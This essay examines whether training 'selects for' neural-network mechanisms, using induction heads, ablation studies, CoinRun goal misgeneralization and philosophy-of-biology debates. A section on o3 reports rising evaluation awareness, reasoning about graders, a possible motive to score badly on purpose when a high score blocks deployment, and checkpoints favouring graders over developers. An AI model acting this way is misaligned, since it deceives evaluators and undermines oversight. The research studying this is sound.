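If a head formed during training because copying improved predictions, then changing how often copying does so should change the head. Singh and colleagues saw effects of this kind in their small task, where adding characters slowed matching and adding labels slowed copying. To run this test on real text, a researcher first has to find the passages where copying improves predictions.

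Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much each training sequence $z$ contributes to a chosen head:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the head's weights, $L(z)$ for the loss on the sequence, and $H$ for how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The function $f$ measures what the head does. For an induction head, it is how much the head's output raises the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, measured on repeated random tokens. The formula describes how $f$ changes if the sequence counts slightly more in training. The sequence then pushes the head's weights, which move further in directions where the loss curves less, and this movement changes $f$.

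Suppose a head has a single weight, the sequence's gradient is $-0.6$, the curvature is 2, and $f$ rises by 0.5 per unit of the head's weight. Giving the sequence a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the head's weight by $0.6\varepsilon/2 = 0.3\varepsilon$, which raises $f$ by $0.15\varepsilon$.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but Chen, Luo and Pan apply the formula while the head is still forming. They also approximate $H$ and leave out effects that reach the head through other components, such as the previous-token head. So the scores are best used to pick candidates for the real test, which is to retrain the network with those candidates removed or repeated.

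The researchers ran this experiment on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest, the strongest induction head forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model sees about a million sequences. The researchers took the 100,000 sequences with the highest scores and either blocked the model from learning from them or inserted extra copies just before that window. In the larger models, they also used about a tenth of the sequences from the period when the head forms, a far smaller share of the whole training text.

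Removing the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had hardly any effect. Many of the high-scoring sequences were XML, LaTeX, program code or tables of data, and some were meaningless repeated strings. As a stricter control, Chen, Luo and Pan added sequences that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens but weren't chosen by score. These helped less than the high-scoring ones, so the method had picked out more than simple repetition.

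In-context learning, the ability to make good use of earlier text, emerged later when the induction heads formed late and earlier when they formed early. But the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers had removed sequences or repeated them. In one test, the researchers blocked 95% of the sequences for a stretch of training, and the smallest model's induction heads still grew.

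That similar final strength isn't evidence against selection for copying, because the remaining text still contained plenty of repetition and so still rewarded copying. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the heads as a product of the training text as a whole. But when Şahin and colleagues removed the direct reward for copying, almost no strong matching heads formed. Removing nearly all of the reward can therefore affect whether the heads form, whereas removing a small part changes how fast they do.

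### Why the shift in in-context learning isn't enough

Chen, Luo and Pan call the linked change direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that hidden confounders remain possible. The common-cause objection still partly applies, because training on a page of XML updates the whole network and could improve some other mechanism that also uses earlier text.

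Even if the induction heads produced the entire change, that would not show that training selected them for in-context learning in general. Suppose training strengthened a head only because it completed repeated strings in XML files. The finished head would also help the model reuse names from earlier in a news article, so removing the XML would delay both the head and the model's skill with names. The same two delays would occur if training had favoured the wider ability from the start. The experiment establishes that highly repetitive text affects how quickly the heads form.

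The measure of in-context learning adds to the problem. Late tokens are easier to predict partly because phrases recur, so some of the linked change in this measure is copying, measured a second time.

A claim about selection can concern induction heads in general or one particular head. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some induction heads and strengthened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26. The text that rewards copying may explain why the network has induction heads without explaining why this particular head is one of them. Chen, Luo and Pan checked that different seeds gave similar rankings of the training sequences, but they kept Pythia's original seeds when they retrained the models, so their results don't show how often some heads weaken while others strengthen.

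### Removing a part and resuming training

Another experiment is to ablate the part and then continue training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, started with DistilBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and repeated the fine-tuning. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the names and raises few false alarms.

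| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After 2 more passes through the data | 0.915 |
| After 8 more passes | 0.928 |

The ability returned quickly, but in a different part of the network. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining, a layer nearer the middle did. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before. One originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

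The ability's recovery after retraining shows that fine-tuning favoured *some* way of recognising place names at that time. It does not test whether fine-tuning selected the original neurons, because resumed training would restore the ability whichever task had first produced them. They may well have come from pretraining, where they could have helped to predict missing words in text about travel or war.

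The experiment also needs a control that removes the same number of random neurons. In DistilGPT2, another small model, Lo and colleagues found that removing the place-name neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The place-name neurons were therefore less important than average in that model. After eight more training passes, the model without them scored 0.507, higher than before the removal. Some of that gain probably came from the extra training, and giving an intact model the same training would show how much.

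Training may have selected a part even if that part fails to grow back. Ordinary training reliably produces a sharp rise in syntactic attention, but when Chen and colleagues suppressed this attention for too long, the rise never came because the network had already found another strategy. The step size is also small late in pretraining, so even a part that the loss strongly favours might return too slowly to notice.

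Researchers can learn more from removing a component if they then resume training separately on ordinary text and on text with little repetition. If an induction head grows back only on the ordinary text, repetition was probably maintaining it. This would be evidence that the head has a function on the modern-history theory, but it wouldn't show how the head originated.

### A design for one claim

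Suppose someone wants to test the claim that the first 3,000 steps of training a 14-million-parameter Pythia model selected its strongest induction head for copying the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The model is small enough to train many times. All of Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments together took about 800 A100 GPU-hours.

The main intervention should change the reward for copying and as little else as possible. Let $M$ be the set of predictions for which the current token has already occurred in the text, so that an induction head has something to copy. The experimenter multiplies the loss on these predictions by a number $r$:

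$$L_r = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t \notin M} \ell_t + r\sum_{t \in M} \ell_t\right)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on prediction $t$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. With $r = 1$ this is ordinary training. With $r = 0$, copying after an exact match brings neither reward nor penalty.

$M$ has to include the cases in which copying gives the wrong answer, such as "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley". If the experimenter left out only the cases in which copying works, training on the remaining cases would penalize copying. Such a penalty might explain why, in Şahin and colleagues' experiment, most of the best-matching heads in the altered model made the matching token *less* likely.

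| Arm | Change to training | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $r = 1$ | The head forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| No reward | $r = 0$ | No head forms, or only a weak one |
| Half reward | $r = 0.5$ | The head forms late |
| Double reward | $r = 2$ | The head forms early |
| Random omission | Leave out as many predictions as in the no-reward arm, chosen at random | The head still forms, perhaps a little late |
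| Late removal | $r = 1$ until the head forms, then $r = 0$ | The head weakens, if copying was also maintaining it |

Most words in a long text have occurred before, so $M$ could cover most of the predictions. Shorter texts would keep $M$ smaller, but their length must be the same in every arm. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. If that holds here, halving the length would make the head form in about a quarter of the time, and this effect could easily be larger than the differences between the arms.

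The experiment needs two further checks. In the normal arm, the experimenter ablates the head at frequent checkpoints to confirm that it was already copying and lowering the training loss while it was growing. In the no-reward arm, the model should still learn things that don't depend on copying, such as common word pairs. If it doesn't, the altered loss has damaged learning in general, and a missing induction head is only weak evidence for selection.

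The experimenter should run each seed through all six arms with the same starting weights and the same order of text. The strongest induction head in the normal arm is the target for that seed. In the other arms, the experimenter measures that head and also the strongest induction head anywhere in the network, in case a different head takes on the role. If the change to the loss made no difference, the chance that the target head would be weaker in the no-reward arm for all five of five seeds is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Before the first run, the experimenter should decide when a head counts as formed and how large a difference matters.

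If the head fails to form without the reward, forms after random omission, and forms earlier as the reward increases, the claim has passed a hard test. It would still not distinguish between the benefits of copying, such as closing XML tags and repeating names. Separating them requires training text in which they no longer occur together.

The strongest evidence against the claim would be a head that forms just as early and just as strongly in the no-reward arm, in every seed. Even then, the claim could be true if exact copying built the head in the normal run, but without a reward for exact matches the head grew because it helped with near matches, such as "cat" and "cats". Similarly, if a second assassin would have fired had the first missed, the first shot still caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway.

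To rule this out, the experimenter has to examine the normal run. At each step, the gradient for the head's weights is a sum over predictions, so it splits into a part from the predictions in $M$ and a part from the other predictions. An accounting method like Loss Change Allocation can then show how much of the head's growth came from each part. If the head forms on time without the reward, and the predictions in $M$ contributed almost nothing to its growth in the normal run, then training did not select it for copying.

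## Which of several useful effects was a mechanism selected for?

An induction head that closes XML tags can also repeat people's names. Even if researchers showed that training selected the head for copying, they wouldn't know which of these benefits had strengthened it. Philosophers of biology have long argued about how to choose between effects that occur together, often using a toy as their first example.

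In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that holds balls of different sizes on several levels, with holes between the levels that get narrower towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls fall all the way. Suppose that all the smallest balls happen to be green. The balls at the bottom are both small and green, but they got there because they are small. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness.

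Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. In Sober's sorting toy, only the small balls fit through the holes to the bottom, and all the small balls are green. The toy selects for smallness and not for greenness, because a small red ball would have reached the bottom and a large green one would not.

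Gradient descent doesn't sort parts into winners and losers as the toy does, but the distinction doesn't depend on sorting. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, imagines a few birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One pair gets energy from its food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Its genes spread faster, so there is selection for a fast metabolism even though all the other birds breed too and none are filtered out.

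### The frog and the fly

A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a pellet, but such things were usually flies where frogs evolved, so frogs that snapped at them got fed. Artiga (2011) uses this example in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* to explain the indeterminacy problem. Was the frog's mechanism selected for detecting flies, for detecting food, or for detecting small dark moving things?

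The answer matters for teleosemantics, which holds that what a state represents depends on its function. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it if the mechanism is for detecting flies, but not if the mechanism is for detecting small dark moving things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's snapping was selected for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. As long as the small dark moving things are flies, the frog eats equally well under either description. He and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made a more general argument in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. If selection favoured one of two perfectly correlated traits and not the other, then the favoured trait would have spread without it. They held that only a mind choosing between the traits, or a law about which traits win, could make this true.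 Natural selection has no mind, and they thought there were no such laws.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" describes a cause, and that scientists routinely separate causes from correlations. They could muffle a heart's sound while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while keeping the sound, and see which change harmed the animal. They can also knock out each of two correlated genes in turn, and then both. Fodor later denied that the book rules out selection for only one of two correlated traits. He said its main thesis was that there can be no general *theory* of what selection favours.

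Sober's reply works well for the heart, because the heart's sound didn't benefit the animal. The frog is a harder case because both properties of the fly mattered. The fly's small, dark, moving appearance triggered the tongue, and its nutrients kept the frog alive.

Millikan bases her answer on the benefit, asking what had to be true on past occasions for the signal to help the frog's prey-catching system do its job. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so she concludes that the signal represents "frog food". Her defenders add that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something else that was food.

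Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths objected that this reasoning goes too far. If food had not improved fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch food either, so by the same reasoning every such mechanism in nature is for detecting fitness-enhancing things. They thought several descriptions of the frog could be true at once, each suited to a different branch of biology. Artiga complains that this makes what a frog represents depend on the biologist's interests.

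Neander instead starts from the science of vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects that in mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents visible surface features before invisible properties such as being nutritious. Millikan's theory can leave out the visible features altogether. Neander's view is closer to saying that the frog represents something small, dark and moving.

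We can explain why the frog has the mechanism without deciding what the frog represents. Fred Dretske, another defender of teleosemantics, pointed out that if selection favoured a signal for indicating something distant, it also favoured the signal for indicating the nearer thing that revealed the distant one. The frog detects food by detecting small dark moving things, so selection favoured the mechanism for doing both. Similarly, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. This lets it copy that token forward, which lowers the loss. Training could select the head for every step. Two cues that could each do the same job separately raise a different problem.

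### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a small network learns to sort pictures into groups A and B. In the training set, every picture in A shows a red circle and every picture in B shows a blue square.

| Picture | In the training set? | Group according to colour | Group according to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | A | A |
| Blue square | Yes | B | B |
| Red square | No | A | B |
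| Blue circle | No | B | A |

The network receives colour as 2 for red or −2 for blue, and shape as 1 for a circle or −1 for a square. It multiplies these numbers by the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and adds the results. The right output is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, so for both kinds of training picture the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2w_c - w_s)^2$$

The loss is zero whenever $2w_c + w_s = 1$. The network can achieve this using only colour ($w_c = 0.5$), only shape ($w_s = 1$) or a mixture. The loss therefore gives no reason to say that training selected the network for tracking one cue rather than the other.

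Gradient descent still gives colour the larger weight. If both weights start at zero, $w_c$ grows twice as fast as $w_s$, because the colour signal is twice as strong. Training ends with $w_c = 0.4$ and $w_s = 0.2$. Colour then supplies 0.8 of the output and shape 0.2, so the network gives a red square a score of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and puts it in group A.

An optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, would raise both weights at about the same rate. Without weight decay, both would end near one third, and colour would supply two thirds of the output. If colour were encoded as 1 and −1 instead, the two cues would contribute equally under either method. Colour and shape predict the groups equally well, so the preference for colour comes from how the inputs are encoded and how the optimiser adjusts the weights.

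Larger networks have such preferences too, though they are harder to calculate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal when the substitutes are easier to learn. A substitute may use simpler features, use features that suit the architecture and training method, or provide more frequent feedback than the goal.

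### Does a preference for the easier cue count as selection?

Under the working definition, both weights in the example have selected effects. Using colour lowered the loss and strengthened $w_c$, and using shape lowered the loss and strengthened $w_s$. But it doesn't follow that training selected for colour *over* shape.

Colour did more to lower the loss, but this difference comes from the strength of the colour signal. In a small step of gradient descent, a weight's contribution to lowering the loss is proportional to its slope squared, so $w_c$ contributes four times as much as $w_s$. If we halved the colour signal, the weights would contribute equally, although the pictures and their groups would be the same. So the loss explains why the network learned to use reliable cues, while the encoding and the optimiser explain why it relies mainly on colour. Biologists similarly distinguish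 a variant that spreads because it is fitter from one that is common because mutation often produces it.

Adding weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, complicates this answer. The penalty is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for using only colour and $1^2 = 1$ for using only shape. It is lowest, at 0.20, for a mixture that relies mostly on colour. If the penalty is part of what training favours, then training does select for relying more on colour, because colour needs smaller weights.

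### Separating the cues

A researcher can test the finished network on red squares and blue circles. If it sorts them by colour, it relies mainly on colour, which is a fact about its present causal role.

If we retrain the network on a set that includes red squares and blue circles, grouped by shape, shape becomes the more reliable cue and the network should learn to rely on it. This shows what training would favour on the new data, but not that the original training favoured shape. Similarly, frogs that evolved among flies shaped like red triangles would tell us little about why real frogs snap at dark specks.

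Retraining with one cue missing is closer to knocking out a gene. A researcher could train one network on grey shapes and another on coloured blobs that are all the same shape. If both networks learn to sort the pictures, each cue is enough on its own. The researcher would still need to examine the original run to find out how much each cue contributed when both were present.

### The coin at the end of the level

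Langosco and colleagues separated cues after training in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have had a slight influence on its behavior.

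Only the coin earned a reward, so the coin and the right-hand end differ from colour and shape in the invented dataset. The coin is more like the frog's food, and the way to the right is like the dark speck. Running right became a habit because it led to coins, so it is reasonable to say that training selected the habit for getting coins. But someone who knew only this would have expected the agent to look for the coin when the coin was moved. We can know what benefit training selected a mechanism for without knowing what the mechanism will do when its usual cue no longer leads to that benefit.

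"Going to the end" was ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts, gave its highest values to positions touching the wall. So the critic and the part that acts relied on different cues, even though they were trained together.

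In another experiment, researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The line in training was always both yellow and diagonal, so the reward could not have favoured colour over shape. As in the invented network, the preference must come from something else, such as the architecture or the optimiser.

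In a third game, the agent needed a key to open each chest, but only opening a chest earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often went on collecting keys it didn't need before opening the last chests. Training had probably selected for collecting keys as a means of opening chests.

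A little variety during training can change which cue an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere.

But levels that separate the cues can be too rare to affect what the agent learns. If only one level in 1,000 puts the coin somewhere else, an agent that misses it there loses at most about 0.1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can then produce an agent with the wrong goal. It proposes instead minimising the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most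 it could have got. An agent that runs past the coin has a large regret on that level, however rare such levels are. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. An agent learned to pursue the coin by training further on levels with moved coins, without any reward information on those levels.

### Did training select for evaluation awareness?

A language model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably being tested. This matters for safety because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen during one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model. In alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as lying or sabotage, the share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage used reinforcement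 learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no alignment tasks.

The rise has at least three possible explanations. Reasoning about tests may have earned the model more reward, in which case training selected for it. Or training may have improved the model's general reasoning, making it better at detecting contrived scenarios. Remarks about testing could also be like the green balls. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a response that earns more reward than average becomes more probable as a whole, including any remarks that contributed nothing to the reward. If responses that mentioned testing also tended to contain better work, there would be selection *of* these remarks but not selection *for* them.

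*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, suggests that training probably did not select directly for recognising alignment tests. In tests of the model's capabilities, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test stayed at zero throughout this stage. If the same was true of the training tasks, training could not have rewarded the model for mentioning alignment tests.

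Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will check the model's code. Metagaming rose in both capability and alignment tests, so it is a better candidate for selection than recognising alignment tests, which could then be a by-product of metagaming or of better reasoning.

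Three experiments could help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If training selected for metagaming | If metagaming is a by-product of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete remarks about grading from the model's reasoning on training tasks, then let it continue | Reward falls more than when other remarks of similar length are missing | Reward falls no more than that |
| Retrain, leaving these remarks out of the weight updates | Metagaming rises much less | Metagaming rises about as much |
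| Retrain on equally hard tasks where guessing about the grader can't help | Metagaming rises much less | Metagaming rises about as much |

If metagaming were like the green balls, deleting the remarks would reduce reward only slightly, but excluding them from the updates would still slow their rise. Excluding them resembles leaving copying out of the loss, because it neither rewards nor penalises the remarks. Penalising them would be less informative, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning about graders.

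Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report any of these experiments, but some of their results are relevant. In one test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. This is evidence against the idea that the model mentioned grading more often only because it wrote more, but its reasoning may still have improved.

In another test, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. A general improvement in spotting tests doesn't easily explain the difference. However, a model that had become better at reasoning might mention the evaluation more when it has a reason to score badly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest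 that large amounts of reinforcement learning might select for metagaming because it helps earn reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated two cues that usually agree in training, namely what a grader rewards and what users or developers want. They took checkpoints from an o3 capabilities run and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain style of Python code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leaders, prefers the opposite style. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was the grader gap:

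$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's preference. If one copy used the style 70% of the time and the other 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while similar gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small, so training did more than make the model better at following preferences in general. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model likewise came to follow hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on. We would expect these results if training selected for following graders. However, these tests, like moving the coin in CoinRun, show which cue a checkpoint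 uses but not whether using it earned the model more reward during training.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models are better at detecting tests, which fits the by-product explanation because larger models generally reason better. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* follows an openly published model through its training stages. Remarks about being tested were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, and rose when the model learned from example answers. They fell sharply during training on preferences between answers, then rose again during reinforcement learning. Of two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, the one trained longer made roughly twice as many such remarks. Better reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the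 fall during preference training.

A model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six openly available models, a simple probe of internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. In o3, metagaming in the record-falsifying test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses between the end of the capabilities stage and release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down.

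## Does the history matter once the present role is known?

To find out what training selected a mechanism for, researchers usually have to retrain the network, which many can't do. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra says access to checkpoints is rare, and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer. A researcher who already knows what an attention head does now might reasonably ask whether learning its history is worth the effort.

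### The case for ignoring history

A network's weights settle how it responds to every input. Let $w$ be the weights, $h$ the training history, $x$ an input and $y$ an output. Then

$$P(y \mid x, w, h) = P(y \mid x, w)$$

Once we know the network's weights, learning its training history doesn't change what we should expect it to do, even on prompts nobody has tried. So if we could fully explain how the weights produce the outputs, we wouldn't need the history to explain any of the network's behaviour.

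Many anatomists work this way, and Amundson and Lauder defend them. Suppose an anatomist studies how a fish crushes snails. One jaw muscle pulls a bone into position at a particular moment in the crushing cycle, and that is the muscle's function in crushing. If someone discovers that the fish also makes mating sounds with its jaw, the anatomist can study the muscle in that setting too, but its function in crushing stays the same. Learning which of the two uses natural selection favoured wouldn't change that function either.

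Some anatomists study capacities that an animal never uses. Amundson and Lauder describe a proposal by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert to test a muscle at 40% of its resting length, although the muscle never contracts by more than 10% during the animal's life. Evolution can co-opt such unused capacities. The equivalent for a network is to test an attention head on text unlike anything in its training. A record of what training selected could not replace that test.

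Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that understanding how a trained system's parts work together lets people predict and control it in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons in the trained model that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

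### The case for studying it

Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Researchers might find a neuron that makes a model produce more French when they increase its activity. She says that this finding doesn't explain why the model works as it does, and that we need to know why to predict its future behaviour.

If we fully understood a model's weights, knowing its training history wouldn't improve our predictions of what it does now. But the history could still help us predict what the model will be like after more training, or what a different training run will produce.

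Biderman and colleagues distinguish asking why a model gave a certain output from asking why it developed the behaviour. An explanation based on one set of weights covers that model, whereas an explanation of the training process can cover every model the process produces. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties.

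A finished model isn't enough for predicting memorisation. A developer may want to know which passages a large model will memorise while there is still time to remove them. Earlier work that Biderman and colleagues cite found that partly trained checkpoints of a model predicted its final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did.

They also criticise repairs that don't address the cause. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Someone who knew which components produced the bias could have made a better repair, but the next model trained on the same pictures would probably have needed repairing too.

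CLIP's mistake with the apple can also support this side. CLIP learned to predict which text accompanied each image on the internet. Captions probably often repeat words visible in the picture, in which case reading those words would have lowered the loss. If that is why CLIP reads labels, other models trained the same way are likely to make the same mistake, and we can expect it without looking inside them.

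### How far each argument reaches

The case for ignoring history assumes a complete account of the network, which nobody has for a large language model, so history can still provide evidence about present roles. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra considers the finding that language models represent grammatically linked words as close together. This might mean that the models use grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. She thinks the way some models learn lets us be more confident that they use grammar. They pick up short-range patterns first, and learn long-distance links more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases.

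Someone who cares only about present roles could reply that researchers should test the finished model on linked words that rarely occur together. If that test answered the question, the training history would be helpful but not essential.

Saphra also thinks that timing can correct a misleading ablation. Switching off a neuron might ruin a model's French just because the neuron interacts strongly with much of the network. If the neuron is really responsible for French, we would expect it to develop together with the model's French during training. But the two could also develop together because of a common cause, and Saphra herself says that causal claims require interventions.

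She concedes that some claims need no training history. People knew that eyes see long before anyone knew about evolution. Similarly, researchers can establish from a finished model that certain neurons respond to a certain property, or that some information is still accessible inside it.

The anatomists' position partly depends on how hard it is to study past selection. Amundson and Lauder describe experiments on model insects in which very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped the insects warm up. Selection may therefore have favoured wings first for controlling temperature and later for flying, but nobody can say at what wing size the change happened.

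Even when biologists can watch selection, they may not know which trait it acted on. If insects that fly for longer mate more successfully, wing area, muscle enzymes and body size may all change over generations, along with leg length, which has no obvious connection with flight. Biologists would know that selection favoured long flights, but not which of these traits it favoured for making flights longer.

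Missing historical evidence is a weaker excuse for interpretability researchers than for biologists. Biologists have to guess what ancient wings were like, but as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, anyone running the training can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. Interpretability researchers still share the problem of traits that change together, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights at every step.

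Anatomists also study how functions change over time. Amundson and Lauder describe research that follows changes in causal-role functions from one group of animals to another without asking what selection favoured. Researchers could similarly track how an attention head's causal role changes during training by ablating it at many checkpoints. This may be enough for much of what Biderman and colleagues hope for, and some of it needs less. Scaling laws, for example, predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation used in training, without any information about what its components do.

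Selected effects matter for a narrower group of questions. A developer who wants to keep a mechanism out of the next model needs to know which of its effects training rewarded in this one. Removing the reward for copying text may prevent the mechanism if training produced it because it copied text, but could be useless if training produced it for another reason.

### Does calling a part broken require a history?

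Defenders of selected-effect functions, including Neander, also argue from malfunction. Calling a part defective requires a standard, and they take that standard from past selection.

Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists can identify a malformed heart by its tissue, its connections and how it developed in the embryo, without knowing what selection favoured. This explains how they know the organ is a heart, but not why a heart that can't pump is defective. Their method also relies on a different kind of history, because anatomists count organs in different species as the same organ when the species inherited it from a common ancestor.

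*Rethinking Functions* defends the goal-contribution account, which bases the standard on an organism's goals instead. A heart that can't pump is defective because it doesn't contribute to survival as hearts regularly do. This account is hard to apply to a language model, which doesn't have to survive or reproduce, so people would have to decide which goals count.

Training history can supply conflicting standards for judging a component, and the developer still has to choose between them. For example, if later training weakens a copying head because raters dislike repetition, the head no longer does its job by the standard of pretraining, but it has improved by the standard of the later training.

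A mechanism can also cause errors by doing exactly what training selected it for. If a model repeats a popular myth because its training text often did, the mechanism behind the false answer is working properly in the selected-effect sense, but users will still want it fixed. Knowing the history helps in choosing the remedy, since a mechanism that training never finished building may need more training, whereas one that learned the myth needs different training text.

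### Five claims and the evidence they need

People who disagree about the value of history can still agree on which claims depend on it. "This head is for copying" could mean any of the following, with "the capacity" standing for the ability to copy repeated text:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The head changes the output when removed | An ablation with a stated replacement, inputs and metric, compared with ablations of random heads |
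| It contributes to the capacity on stated inputs | Realistic replacements that change the output as its supposed role predicts, with a check for general disruption |
| It arose with the capacity | Measurements of both at checkpoints before, during and after the change, in more than one run |
| It was needed for learning the capacity | Training runs in which suppressing the head prevents the capacity from developing, while equally strong suppression of something else does not |
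| Training selected it for the capacity | Retraining without the reward for copying, and evidence from the original run that copying lowered the loss and so strengthened or protected the head |

The evidence generally gets harder to collect further down the table, but a claim doesn't imply the ones above it. A vestige, for example, can satisfy the last claim but not the first. Training can also select a head that wasn't necessary, if another head would have learned to copy in its absence. So a researcher who has shown that a head was selected for copying still has to ablate it to find out whether it copies now.

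The first two claims are about one set of weights, so a report should name the checkpoint. The last is about a particular run and stage of training, so a report should name those too.

### Auditing a claim about selection

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, make claims of several of these kinds about two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained new sparse autoencoders on four layers of each model at each of seven checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treated two features from successive checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens was similar enough.

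In the smaller model, 51 features lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Stecher and colleagues call them "persistent carriers" and argue that the model's other features organise themselves around them. The researchers removed all 51 together and measured the loss to see how much the model relied on them.

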